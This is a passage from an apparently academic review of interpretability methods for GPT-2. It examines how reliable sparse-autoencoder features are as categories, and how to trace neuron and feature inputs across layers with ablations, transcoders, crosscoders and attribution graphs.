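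| 24,576 | biological and psychological concepts | alyst, ocrin, iatric, rencies | .068% |
| 49,152 | division, separation, or categorization | ed, ing, partition | .008% |

The first feature, however, may simply detect the token "class", since all ten endings that Neuronpedia lists as its promoted tokens complete a word that begins with "class", such as "classically" or "classmates". The second feature promotes "iatric", as in "psychiatric", but also "rencies", as in "currencies", which doesn't fit its Neuronpedia label. The third promotes "partition" itself and endings that could follow it, so Neuronpedia's label may be much too broad. These data don't show that the three features belong to one concept.

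Their falling firing rates don't show it either. About 43 features are active per token in all three dictionaries, so the average feature must fire less often as the dictionary grows. The average rate, which is the number of active features divided by the dictionary size, falls from 1.38% for 3,072 features to 0.17% for 24,576 and 0.09% for 49,152. Three features chosen at random, one from each dictionary, would usually show a decline too.

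Comparing decoder directions is more reliable than comparing labels. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask compared the dictionary of 1,536 features with the one of 768. In the larger dictionary, 657 features had a cosine of at most .7 with every feature in the smaller one. Adding these to the smaller dictionary one at a time reduced its reconstruction error in 628 cases. One of the 657 fires on "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a cosine of about .3. Of the other 879 features, 598 made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller dictionary already covered most of their information. A larger dictionary therefore adds new categories as well as dividing old ones.

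Features in the largest dictionary can also be mixtures, so it isn't necessarily the best one. Leask and colleagues use the example of blue squares. A small dictionary can represent three colors and three shapes with six features, while a larger one may have a feature for each of the nine combinations. The combined features have a lower sparsity penalty. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, each with a strength of 1, using both gives a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature along the diagonal reproduces the same vector with an activation of √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41λ.

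A combined feature reduces the autoencoder's activity by the same amount even if GPT-2 processes color and shape separately. The autoencoder may therefore have combined the two categories itself, so the feature is weak evidence that GPT-2 combined them, as Pichat's thesis requires.

To see how common such mixtures are, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 directions of its own, used about four of them to reconstruct each original feature, and explained 55% of the variance. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with "E". GPT-4o-mini correctly chose which of five features matched a set of parts 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

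Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete, that features in large ones can often be divided, and that no size gives a unique list of basic units. They recommend choosing a size to suit the task. A dictionary of 768 features may be enough to test whether GPT-2 distinguishes days from other words, while a question about Friday needs a larger one. Neither dictionary contains the definitive weekday category, so researchers should state the dictionary's size with every claim about a feature.

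### General features that fall silent

Larger dictionaries can also damage general features, a problem called feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a dictionary with one feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The general feature should also fire on "lion", but the specific one may prevent this. The penalty is again the reason, because one active feature can replace two if the "lion" direction already includes the part that means "starts with L".

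Feature absorption creates a problem for anyone who infers categories from the tokens that activate a feature. Suppose a dictionary has an "animal" feature and separate features for "dog", "cat" and "horse", and these three have absorbed the animal component. The animal feature then fires on "trout" and "weasel" but not on "dog", "cat" or "horse". Its tokens suggest a category of uncommon animals, although GPT-2 may represent the familiar ones as animals too.

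Absorption also makes subcategories hard to recognise, because the parent feature doesn't fire in cases where the child feature does, though it would be expected to. Ablation can mislead for the same reason. If removing the "animal" feature doesn't change how GPT-2 continues a sentence about a dog, the "dog" feature may still carry the animal information.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured the problem in published dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2, using the first letters of words. It trained probes on the k most useful features for each letter. Going from one feature to two raised the F1 score sharply for L, which indicates splitting, but hardly changed it for N. The paper then measured how often a letter's features failed to fire on words where a more specific feature represented the letter instead. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of this absorption, so researchers who choose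 a large dictionary to find subcategories risk losing the parent category.

### Days and months on a circle

The seven weekday features also have an order. Joshua Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for features that take more than one direction to represent. They trained an autoencoder, sorted its features into clusters, and used one cluster at a time to reconstruct the activations. They then used a statistical test to pick out clusters that didn't break down into independent features. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, reports that in layer 7 the days from Monday to Sunday formed a circle in order. The months also formed a circle, and the years of the twentieth century lay along an arc.

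On an ideal circle, day k, counting from zero, has the position

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Neighbouring days have a cosine of .62, and days three steps apart have one of −.90. Tuesday and Sunday are equally far from Monday and have the same first coordinate, so they differ only in the second. The category "day of the week" therefore needs two dimensions to specify the day, besides whatever marks a word as a day. An autoencoder can cover the circle with seven separate features, but the list of features doesn't show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday.

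The circles are unlikely to be accidents of plotting. Seven points can lie around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring starting point and direction, so random positions would match the calendar once in 360 cases. Engels and colleagues chose to plot the weekdays on the second and third principal components, which makes a lucky match somewhat more likely. Twelve months, however, have about 20 million possible orders.

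A circle could still come from how often months occur together in the text rather than from any calculation with dates. If neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones, Nava and Wyart's co-occurrence account of hierarchies would also predict a circle. The strongest patterns in such data are waves over the year, and using two of them as coordinates places the months in a circle.

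A reader commenting on *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* proposed a test for split features. If the features that replace a general one often fire together, they probably span a shared subspace. If they almost never do, they are alternatives in a taxonomy, like species of animal. The commenter suggested trying the test on weekdays, which fit both cases because a token names only one day but the directions for the days lie in the same plane. A researcher therefore has to check the features' directions as well as how often they fire together.

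### Training the autoencoder again

A feature that depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights is a poor candidate for a category in the model. To measure this dependence, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least .7 with those of the same feature in the other run. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. In Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even with nine runs, about 35% of the features occurred in only one. Some of these features still had high-scoring explanations.

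Results for GPT-2 look better, but they depend on the autoencoder's design. Earlier studies with smaller ReLU autoencoders found that more than 90% of GPT-2 features were shared. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and compared them with other designs. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had a match in at most 5%.

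| Design | Active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

The ReLU design gives the most stable features but the worst reconstruction. More training helps TopK only up to a point, and about 8% of the features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

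Unstable features were less important to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features fire less often, but removing them still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones.

Features matched at a cosine of .7 can still differ noticeably between runs, because their directions share only about half of their squared length. But a match at .7 is well above chance, since the best match among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about .14.

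### Untrained models and random directions

Labels don't reliably distinguish a trained model's features from those of an untrained one, as the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states. This can happen because a transformer with random weights still passes on information about which token it received. An autoencoder can turn that information into features for particular words, which are easy to label.

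Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed test on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply and most features were unstable, although features' explanations could still score highly. Testing for stability therefore detects a failure that explanation scores miss. But stability doesn't show that a feature is meaningful, since a stable feature may only detect a common token.

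Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. They trained three versions on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The first had a frozen decoder, so its directions stayed random throughout training. The second had a frozen encoder. The third had a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

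In Gemma, the soft-frozen version performed almost as well as the fully trained one. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained version. Using its labels, GPT-4o-mini identified activating passages with an accuracy of .88, compared with .90. In a test that edits facts such as a city's country without changing others, the soft-frozen version scored .73 and the trained version .72.

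Calling this version "random" overstates it, though, because a direction with a cosine of .8 to its starting value can still have a learned component of length .6 (.8² + .6² = 1). With fully random decoder directions, the explained variance fell to 58% and the editing score to between .57 and .62. Training the directions therefore matters, but the usual scores are too insensitive to show whether the trained directions are the model's own features.

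Autoencoder features also compare poorly with simple probes. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well the single best feature could identify properties such as a text's topic, its language or a person's profession. At one level of sparsity, the trained autoencoder and the one with fully random decoder directions both reached an accuracy of .70, where guessing would give .50. They attribute such results partly to size, since a few of the tens of thousands of features will fit a concept by luck. They also cite two 2025 studies in which autoencoder features generalised poorly across tasks. A good score for an "animal" feature should therefore be compared with the scores of an ordinary linear probe on the residual stream and the best feature from a frozen autoencoder.

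The most direct test uses artificial data with known features. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and made some features much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and another design recovered three of the 3,200.

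These artificial data may be harder to decompose than GPT-2's activations. Each artificial vector has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, while the dictionaries suggest about 43 in 768 dimensions for GPT-2 small's residual stream, which would make it less crowded. But nobody knows the true number, so we can't tell from a good reconstruction of GPT-2's activations whether an autoencoder found the right features.

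### Stable subspaces and designs for hierarchy

The seed results may arise because different runs find the same region but divide it differently. For example, any two non-parallel directions in the plane of the weekday circle can describe every point on it, so different runs could use different pairs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features are concentrated in fewer dimensions than stable ones, and that the subspace from one run fits the unstable features of other runs well.

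They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had independent directions and 20 shared a plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 independent features in nearly every run, but each of the other 20 in only about a quarter of runs. In GPT-2, however, the unstable features have an effective dimension of about 60% of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. A region that large must contain many concepts, so the result supports the general explanation but doesn't identify any particular category.

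Combining runs also makes features more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several autoencoders, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had far fewer unstable features and explained nearly as much variance as before.

Another reply is to change the training so that general features remain useful. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls, has to reconstruct each activation several times with larger and larger parts of its dictionary:

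L = |x − x̂₁|² + |x − x̂₂|² + |x − x̂₃|² + …

Here x̂₁ uses only the first group of features, x̂₂ the first two groups, and so on. Suppose "animal" is in the first group and "lion" in the third. The first reconstruction can't use the "lion" feature, so it will be poor unless "animal" fires on "lion". This should discourage absorption.

In the artificial data, the Matryoshka design recovered no more features than the two weakest designs. It found more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones. This doesn't fairly test what the design is for, because the artificial features were independent and weren't organized into categories and subcategories. HierarchicalTopK was the most stable of the TopK designs in GPT-2, but its "hierarchy" is a set of nested limits on the number of active features, so its stability doesn't show that it captures a hierarchy of concepts.

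### What to check before calling a feature a category

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in GPT-2 small that seems to represent animals. The first step is to compare it with a linear probe on several hundred animal words and other nouns, and to report how many common and rare animal words activate it. If the probe classifies "dog" and "horse" as animals but the feature does not activate on them, the researcher should look for more specific features that do. Absorption is likely if the decoder directions of those features have a clearly positive cosine with the "animal" direction.

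The feature should be tested on different words from those used to find it. If each of 24,576 features fired on a random half of the words, there would be a 31% chance that at least one of them perfectly separated eight animals from eight other nouns. The researcher should select the feature on one half of the word list and report its accuracy on the other, then repeat the procedure on three controls, which are a GPT-2 with random weights, an autoencoder with a frozen decoder, and an autoencoder trained on the input embeddings. If the best feature from a control does as well, the original feature's score is not evidence that GPT-2's layers have learned the category.

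Next, the researcher should train at least five more autoencoders with different starting weights. A feature that reappears in only half of all runs would appear in all five about 3% of the time. If a feature has no single match in another run, the researcher can calculate how much of its squared length lies in the space spanned by its ten closest counterparts there. The ten closest of 16,384 random directions would cover about 14%. A much higher share suggests that the autoencoders learned the same subspace but divided it into different features.

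Finally, the researcher should look for the feature's counterparts in a smaller and a larger dictionary by comparing decoder directions. If the feature splits into several in the larger dictionary, they should check how often the new features fire together and whether they have an order, as the weekdays do. If the same arrangement appears when training starts from different weights, the subspace spanned by the new features is a better candidate for the category than any one of them.

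## Tracing how one layer's units are built from earlier ones

A feature that passes these checks is a good candidate for a category in its own layer. To find out whether the layer built it from earlier categories, a researcher has to trace where its input comes from. For an MLP neuron in GPT-2, the first step is to calculate separately the parts that add up to the neuron's input.

### The five parts of a neuron's input

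The stream that reaches the MLP of layer 1 is the sum of the embedding e, the position p, layer 0's attention and MLP outputs a₀ and m₀, and layer 1's attention output a₁. One can build layer normalisation's mean subtraction and learned scale into the neuron's input weights. With these adjusted weights uⱼ, and with σ for the standard deviation of the whole sum, the input to neuron j before GELU is

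zⱼ = (uⱼ·e + uⱼ·p + uⱼ·a₀ + uⱼ·m₀ + uⱼ·a₁) / σ + constant

Running the model on a text gives σ for every token, so the split is exact for that text. Because removing one part also changes σ, a researcher has to run the model again to see the full effect.

The fourth part is itself a sum. Layer 0's MLP multiplies each neuron's output weights vᵢ by its activation xᵢ and adds up the results, so

uⱼ·m₀ / σ = Σ (uⱼ·vᵢ) xᵢ / σ + constant

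Apart from σ, this is the formula Σ(wx) + b, from which Pichat and colleagues derive priming, attention and phasing. The formula is correct for the layer-0 neurons but omits the other four parts.

The analysis also covers only ten of the 6,400 layer-0 neurons. If a target's connection weights followed a bell curve, the ten largest would account for about 1.6% of the sum of their squares. Real weights may include more extreme values, and a neuron that fires strongly on a token can contribute more than many that barely fire. Ten precursors could still determine the target's response to some tokens, but the weights alone can't show whether they do.

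### What OpenAI's connection strength leaves out

The documentation on Ecosyste.ms defines the connection strength between an earlier neuron i and a later neuron j as

Σ vᵢₖ gₖ wⱼₖ

summed over the 1,600 numbers of the stream. Here vᵢ holds the earlier neuron's output weights, wⱼ the later neuron's input weights, and g the learned scale of the normalisation before the later MLP.

This definition is almost the factor uⱼ·vᵢ in the formula above, but it leaves out the mean subtraction. A neuron that added the same amount to all 1,600 numbers could therefore have a large connection strength, even though normalisation would remove its effect. The definition also leaves out σ, so a precursor can push the target by different amounts on two tokens that activate it equally.

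The strength doesn't depend on how much the earlier neuron fires, either. On a given token, a precursor with a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 0.2 contributes 0.1, while one with a weight of 0.2 and an activation of 3 contributes 0.6. The first would rank higher on OpenAI's list, but the second contributes six times as much. Researchers who want to explain particular taken-tokens should therefore rank precursors by weight times activation on those tokens.

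Finally, the measure covers only the direct route from one neuron to the other. It leaves out the route through layer 1's attention and the direct routes to the target neuron from the embedding and layer 0's attention.

### Two neurons that respond to the same embedding

The missing routes allow another explanation of taken-tokens, the tokens that a precursor and its target share. Neuron 3721 in layer 0 and neuron 121 in layer 1 both respond to "claim" and "allegations". According to Pichat and colleagues, the later neuron extracted these tokens from the earlier one's category. But the embedding of "claim" is part of both neurons' inputs. If their adjusted input weights uᵢ and uⱼ point in similar directions, the same embeddings will activate both, and the neurons would share tokens even without the connection between them.

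In a less direct version of this explanation, layer 0's MLP may use thousands of neurons at once to write the word's identity into the stream again. The target would then depend on layer 0, but no single precursor would supply its category. This version fits well with Lad and colleagues' view of the first layer as an extension of the embedding.

The following figures are invented. They show three possible target neurons that respond equally to "claim", and the same precursor also responds to it. The lower rows give each target neuron's activation after removing one source, with σ and the other contributions held fixed.

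| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Position | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer-0 attention | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The precursor | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| All other layer-0 neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Layer-1 attention | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Constants | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| **Total input** | **3.0** | **3.0** | **3.0** |
| Activation | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
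| Without the precursor | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Without any layer-0 neurons | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Without the direct embedding | 0.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Only neuron B responds mainly to the precursor. Neuron A responds to the embedding, and neuron C responds to a pattern spread across layer 0. Pichat's procedure can't distinguish the three, because "claim" would be a taken-token in every case.

OpenAI's data allow a first check without running the model. The documentation defines the input weight between a token and a neuron by substituting the token's embedding for vᵢ in the formula for connection strength. A researcher can calculate this weight on neuron 121 for every core-token of neuron 3721. If the taken-tokens have much higher input weights than the left-tokens, the embedding alone already favors them. This would support neuron A's pattern, although the weight doesn't measure how much the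 embedding contributes compared with the rest of the stream.

### Removing the precursor

The deciding test is to ablate the precursor and measure how far the target's response to the shared tokens falls. The fall has to be large enough to change the target's category. A small fall is weak evidence, because removing the direct contribution of an active precursor with a positive connection always lowers the target's input, as it does even for neuron A.

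The researcher first runs a large sample of text through the model and calculates the target's average activation for each token. In a second run, the researcher sets the precursor's activation to zero throughout, so that layer 1's attention and normalisation operate on the changed residual stream. The researcher then ranks all tokens again and counts how many taken-tokens leave the target's top 100. Repeating the run with the precursor fixed at its average activation is a useful check, because zero may be an unusual value for it.

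Other ablations serve as comparisons. One removes a layer-0 neuron that is equally active on the same tokens but has almost no connection to the target. Another subtracts the embedding from the target's input while leaving it everywhere else in the model. If the taken-tokens drop out after removing the precursor but stay after removing the embedding's direct part, the target inherited them from the precursor. The opposite result would mean both neurons respond to the embedding independently.

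A null result is harder to interpret, because several units may carry the same information. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed sparse features that stand for a single word and its variants, then converted the stream at the same layer into a prediction and checked the word's rank. In GPT-2 small, the rank stayed within twice its earlier value for only 26.8% of the 220 features they tested in one layer. In two models based on Llama, it did so for 96% to 98%, which they attribute to other features that compensate. The autoencoders also differed between models, so GPT-2 might give a different figure with another autoencoder.

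For Pichat's neurons, the researcher should therefore also ablate all ten precursors together, then every layer-0 neuron that responds to the taken-tokens. Neuron C would still respond without its precursor, and probably without all ten, but not without the larger group.

### Neurons that write what they read

Evidence from GPT-2's weights makes the shared-embedding explanation more plausible, particularly for strongly connected neurons. Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, calls a neuron's input weights its read direction and its output weights its write direction. He compared every write direction with every read direction in GPT-2 and in a larger model, GPT-J. He identifies the GPT-2 version as medium, but the tables in his thesis list 12 layers, the depth of GPT-2 small.

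Kearney found that, for most layers, write directions lined up best with read directions in the same layer. Kearney had expected the best match to be in the next few layers, as it should be if layers pass information forward mainly from neuron to neuron. Neurons in the same layer can't receive one another's output, since they all read the stream before any of them writes to it. Many neurons were aligned with themselves. Those that Kearney calls preserve neurons write in the direction they read, which strengthens what was already there, while erasure neurons write in the opposite direction, which reduces it. In GPT-2, their share seemed highest in layer 1.

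He examined a few preserve neurons more closely. With the neuron in place, the MLP's output along that neuron's direction was highly correlated with its input, but without the neuron, the correlation vanished or became negative. These neurons maintain information already in the residual stream instead of computing a new category.

Suppose that a precursor is a preserve neuron, so its write direction is roughly a positive multiple of its read direction:

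vᵢ ≈ k uᵢ, and therefore uⱼ·vᵢ ≈ k uⱼ·uᵢ

The left side of the second formula is the connection weight, and the right side measures how similarly the two neurons read the stream. Choosing strongly connected pairs therefore also selects pairs that respond to the same embeddings. A control group of unconnected neurons can't separate the effect of the connection from the effect of similar reading, because its members would differ from the connected pairs in both.

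If an erasure neuron has a strong positive connection to a target, the two read roughly opposite directions. When a token activates the erasure neuron, that neuron pushes the target up while the token's embedding pushes it down. The formula Σ(wx) + b predicts the same inheritance from preserve and erasure neurons when their weights and activations are equal. If targets share many tokens with preserve neurons but few with erasure neurons, the overlap depends on the part of the input that the formula omits. Researchers could check this with GPT-2 XL's weights and the group's existing token lists.

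### Categories that come from the surrounding text

The attention terms can supply a category without any earlier MLP neuron. Gibson showed this for layer 0 of GPT-2 small by replacing the current token with "the" throughout a text. This keeps the current embedding constant, so any change in a neuron's response to the context must come from attention.

Six of the layer's heads spread their attention widely over the preceding text. Gibson approximated their combined effect on a neuron by

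Σ kᵢ · cⱼ(tokenᵢ)

where kᵢ depends on how far back a token is and cⱼ is the amount that this kind of token adds to the neuron's input. He calculated these amounts from the model's weights and a single calibration text. Across 1,000 other texts, the approximation had a median correlation of .95 with the heads' true contribution. It was less accurate for texts with an unusual share of common function words, such as the Bible.

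Neuron 704 detects Commonwealth English. Its input rises after words such as "colour", "Labour" and "whilst" and falls after "color", "mom" and "gotten". Other neurons respond to texts about astronomy, religion or programming. No neurons come before these, so each category combines evidence from many embeddings rather than parts of earlier neurons' categories.

Kearney found a similar case for repeated tokens. He controlled for the token's identity and position, so the embedding alone gave no better than 50% accuracy. The best single direction among the write directions of layer 0's neurons reached 65% after the layer's attention block and 92% after its MLP. The MLP therefore made repetition much easier to read from a single direction.

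The features that attention adds also change with depth. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that heads in layers 0 to 3 of GPT-2 small mainly write features for single tokens and pairs of tokens, plus some for fragments of names and some that track context. More complex groups of features, such as those for phrases about reasoning or time and distance, appear in layers 7 and 8. Because the early heads write features for pairs of tokens, a layer-1 neuron can receive information about neighbouring words from the attention blocks in both layer 0 and layer 1.

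### Matching features between layers

Sparse features let researchers look beyond single neurons. The simplest method is to train a separate autoencoder for each layer and check which features fire on the same tokens across layers. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, using 24,576 features per layer and 10 million tokens of text.

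They counted a feature as passed through if its activations correlated at .95 or above with those of some feature in the next layer. By this measure, more than half of the features disappeared at each step, and more than half of the next layer's features were new. In later layers, the share rose to about 80%. They set the threshold by judging whether pairs of machine-written labels seemed to mean the same thing, so the exact shares depend on labels they knew to be unreliable.

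One chain of features shows why labels are a poor guide to change. A feature for the word "panic" can be traced from the stream before layer 0 to the stream before layer 5, with correlations between .96 and .99. Its labels mention anxiety, then intense fear, then the word "panic", then distress, then urgency or crisis. Comparing only the labels would suggest that each layer had reshaped the category. Another pair of features has a correlation of .99, but the earlier one's label describes padding and cushioning, while the later one's describes objects with flat surfaces. The earlier feature actually fires on "pad" and "pads".

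Cho and colleagues used the same autoencoders but compared the directions of features, with a cosine of .3 as the threshold. The two measures give nearly opposite pictures:

| | Balcells and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Correlation of activations, at least .95 | Cosine of directions, at least .3 |
| Matched across layer 0 | Fewer than half | 13% |
| Matched across layer 1 | Fewer than half | 84% |
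| Matched across later layers | Falling to about 20% | 60% to 70% |

A cosine of .3 is a much weaker requirement than a correlation of .95, which explains the higher shares in later layers but not the low share at the start. These autoencoders take the residual stream just before each layer as input, so their "layer 0" contains only the embedding and the position. The step from their "layer 0" to "layer 1" covers everything that GPT-2's layer 0 adds, including its attention.

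Cho and colleagues also compared the 50 main directions of the features before and after each layer. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space. It was above .9 across later layers but only .26 across layer 0, and two random sets of this size would score about .22 in GPT-2 small. The features after layer 0 therefore use almost entirely different main directions from the embedding's features. This makes neuron C's pattern, in which layer 0 as a whole rewrites the token, more plausible. However, a category can move to a new direction without changing its members, so most of the 87% without a match needn't be new categories.

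The same direction can also take on a different role in another layer. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) applied the layer-8 dictionary of GPT-2 small unchanged to other layers. The dictionary left 14% of the variance unexplained in layer 8, 30% in layer 7 and 77% in layer 4. One feature fired on 6% to 38% of the first 40 tokens of a text in layer 8 but on all of them in layer 6. In layer 6, other features that fire early in the text therefore looked like its subcategories, although in layer 8 they mostly fired without it. Researchers who match features by direction therefore need to compare their activations as well.

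Neither measure separates changes in GPT-2 from differences between autoencoders, which can learn some different features even when trained on the same layer. Training a second autoencoder for each layer and matching its features to the first's by the same rule would provide the missing control. If 30% of features had no match between two autoencoders trained on the same layer, only the unmatched share above 30% in comparisons between layers would be evidence of change in GPT-2.

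### Features that resemble AND and OR

The results of Balcells and colleagues that come closest to recombination concern features with two strong predecessors. They define two measures for an earlier feature and a later one:

necessity = share of the later feature's firings in which the earlier one also fires
sufficiency = share of the earlier feature's firings in which the later one also fires

A feature counts as firing here if it reaches at least a fifth of its maximum activation. One feature for "lamb" almost never fires without two features from the layer before (necessity of at least .999 for each), one for references to sheep and one for the word "Lamb" in certain forms. Balcells and colleagues compare this to an AND gate. Their example of an OR gate has two features that fire on "Life" in different names, such as MetLife and Half-Life. When either fires, a later feature for "Life"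 almost always fires too.

Each measure tests only one of the two conditions that define its gate. Suppose the sheep feature and the "Lamb" feature fire together on 300 tokens, and the later feature fires on 100 of these and nowhere else. Both necessity values are 100%, but the later feature doesn't fire on two thirds of the tokens where both earlier features do, so it isn't an AND of them. Establishing an AND also requires knowing how often the later feature fires when both earlier ones do, and establishing an OR requires knowing how often it fires when neither does.

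Some features seem to become more specific in later layers. A feature before layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related one before layer 4 responds mainly to "evidence" in court cases. This resembles Pichat's sub-dimensions, because the later category covers part of the earlier one. But the autoencoder for the earlier layer may have failed to split the word into separate uses. One could test this by measuring how well a probe distinguishes those uses before layer 2.

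Balcells and colleagues also ran ablations in which they removed one feature from the stream, kept the part that the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct, and measured how much features in the next layer changed. For each range of similarity, they sampled ten feature pairs from each of the 11 steps between layers. More similar pairs showed larger effects on average, but they call their measures only weak indicators of the causal effect.

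Removing a feature from the residual stream can also eliminate a later feature that the layer did nothing to compute. If "panic" merely passes through the layer, removing it beforehand also removes the copy that comes out. To test whether the layer builds the later feature, a researcher can remove the earlier one only from the inputs to that layer's attention and MLP, leaving it in the residual stream. If the later feature still weakens, the attention or MLP contributed to it.

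### Transcoders

A transcoder tries to describe that contribution. Where an autoencoder reconstructs its own input, a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output m from its normalised input n:

f = ReLU(W_enc · n + b_enc)
m̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Training minimises |m − m̂|² plus a sparsity penalty like the autoencoder's. Each feature then has a direction for reading, given by the encoder, and one for writing, given by the decoder. If dᵢ is the write direction of a feature in layer 0 and qₖ the read direction of one in layer 1, adjusted for normalisation, then the first contributes

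fᵢ · (dᵢ·qₖ) / σ

to the second's input. The product dᵢ·qₖ is the same for every text, while fᵢ and σ depend on the text. This is the neuron formula again, but with a few active features in place of thousands of neurons.

Suppose layer 0 has one feature for animals and another for farms, and a layer-1 feature fires on "horse" and "cow" in texts about farming. With transcoders, a researcher can calculate how much each earlier feature adds to the layer-1 feature. The calculation must also include what the embedding and attention add. If the animal feature adds 0.2 and the embedding of "horse" adds 1.5, the layer-1 feature responds to "horse" mainly because of the embedding, not the animal feature.

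*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. If so, results for these features would also apply to a thesis about neurons.

### Crosscoders and attribution graphs

Crosscoders avoid the matching problem by learning one dictionary for several layers. The encoder reads the streams of all these layers and produces a single list of features, and a separate decoder for each layer reconstructs that layer's stream:

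f = ReLU(Σ W_enc,ₗ · xₗ + b)
x̂ₗ = W_dec,ₗ · f + bₗ

In a crosscoder, a feature's decoder direction can have a different length in each layer. If the lengths are 0, 0, 0.9 and 1.0 in four successive layers, the feature appears in the third. If they are all close to 1, the feature persists, even if its direction changes between layers. Comparing lengths would make it easier to tell new categories from the new directions that Cho and colleagues found after layer 0. But each feature has one activation for all layers, so a crosscoder can't show which earlier features caused a new one. A category that a later layer computes afresh may also look like one that persisted.

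An attribution graph shows how features affect one another on a particular text. The researcher replaces the MLPs with transcoders, whose features may write to several later layers, and fixes the attention weights and normalisation divisors at the values they had in the original model on that text. The effect of one feature on another's input is then linear. To calculate it, the researcher multiplies the first feature's activation by the weights along each route between them and adds the results. The graph shows the strongest of these links, from the tokens through the features to the predicted word. Because the graph describes a substitute for the model, the researcher has to check important links by changing the same features in the original.

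*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) points out that a circuit made from sparse features holds only for its own input, since other texts activate other features. The second limit it gives is that the method usually replaces activations or MLPs with reconstructions. Among the studies that use such features, it cites transcoder work by Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) and circuit tracing by Ameisen and colleagues (2025).

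The replacement error can be large for a particular link even if the overall fit is good. The layer-8 dictionary of GPT-2 small leaves 14% of the variance unexplained, so the error is typically 37% as long as the activation's distance from its mean (√.14 ≈ .37). A later neuron's input depends on only one direction, and the error may lie mostly along it. A graph can include the error as a separate source, which makes the sum exact but leaves that source without an interpretation. If known features add 1.2 to a neuron's input and the error adds 1.5, the graph doesn't explain why the neuron fires. Researchers should report the error's contribution to each unit they trace.

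As an alternative, Huang and Hahn divide the stream into subspaces that are as independent of one another as possible. In GPT-2 small, they used interchange interventions to find where the model stores information such as the previous token or the subject of a sentence. They scored how concentrated the effect was, from 0 if it was spread evenly over the subspaces to near 1 if it was concentrated in very few. Their method averaged .71, compared with .56 for subspaces made from clusters of sparse features and .21 for random ones. Because the subspaces are the same for every text, researchers could use the model's weights to trace circuits connecting them across layers, which Huang and Hahn propose as future work.

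### What would count as recombination

These studies of GPT-2 don't yet show a layer joining parts of two earlier categories into a new one. Gibson's neurons combine embeddings through attention. Balcells and colleagues found features whose firing patterns fit a combination, but they ablated one feature at a time and didn't test the proposed gates. For the 6,400 target neurons in GPT-2 XL's layer 1, the evidence consists of shared tokens and connection weights.

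The "lamb" feature would be a good first test because its two supposed predecessors are known. A researcher could remove the sheep feature, the "Lamb" feature, or both from the layer's inputs while leaving the stream intact. Suppose each adds 1.0 to the later feature's input, and that feature activates by the amount its input exceeds 1.5. Its activation would be 0.5 with both present and zero with either one missing. If the real feature behaves this way on new texts, the layer needs both categories to produce the new one. If it still fires with both removed, it gets "lamb" from another source, most likely the token's own representation in the stream.

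## Testing whether the model uses a category in more than one place

Even if the ablations show that a layer of GPT-2 builds the "lamb" feature from two earlier ones, GPT-2 might use that feature for only one kind of prediction. To show that it reuses the feature, a researcher has to find the feature in one task and change it in another.

### The reuse test

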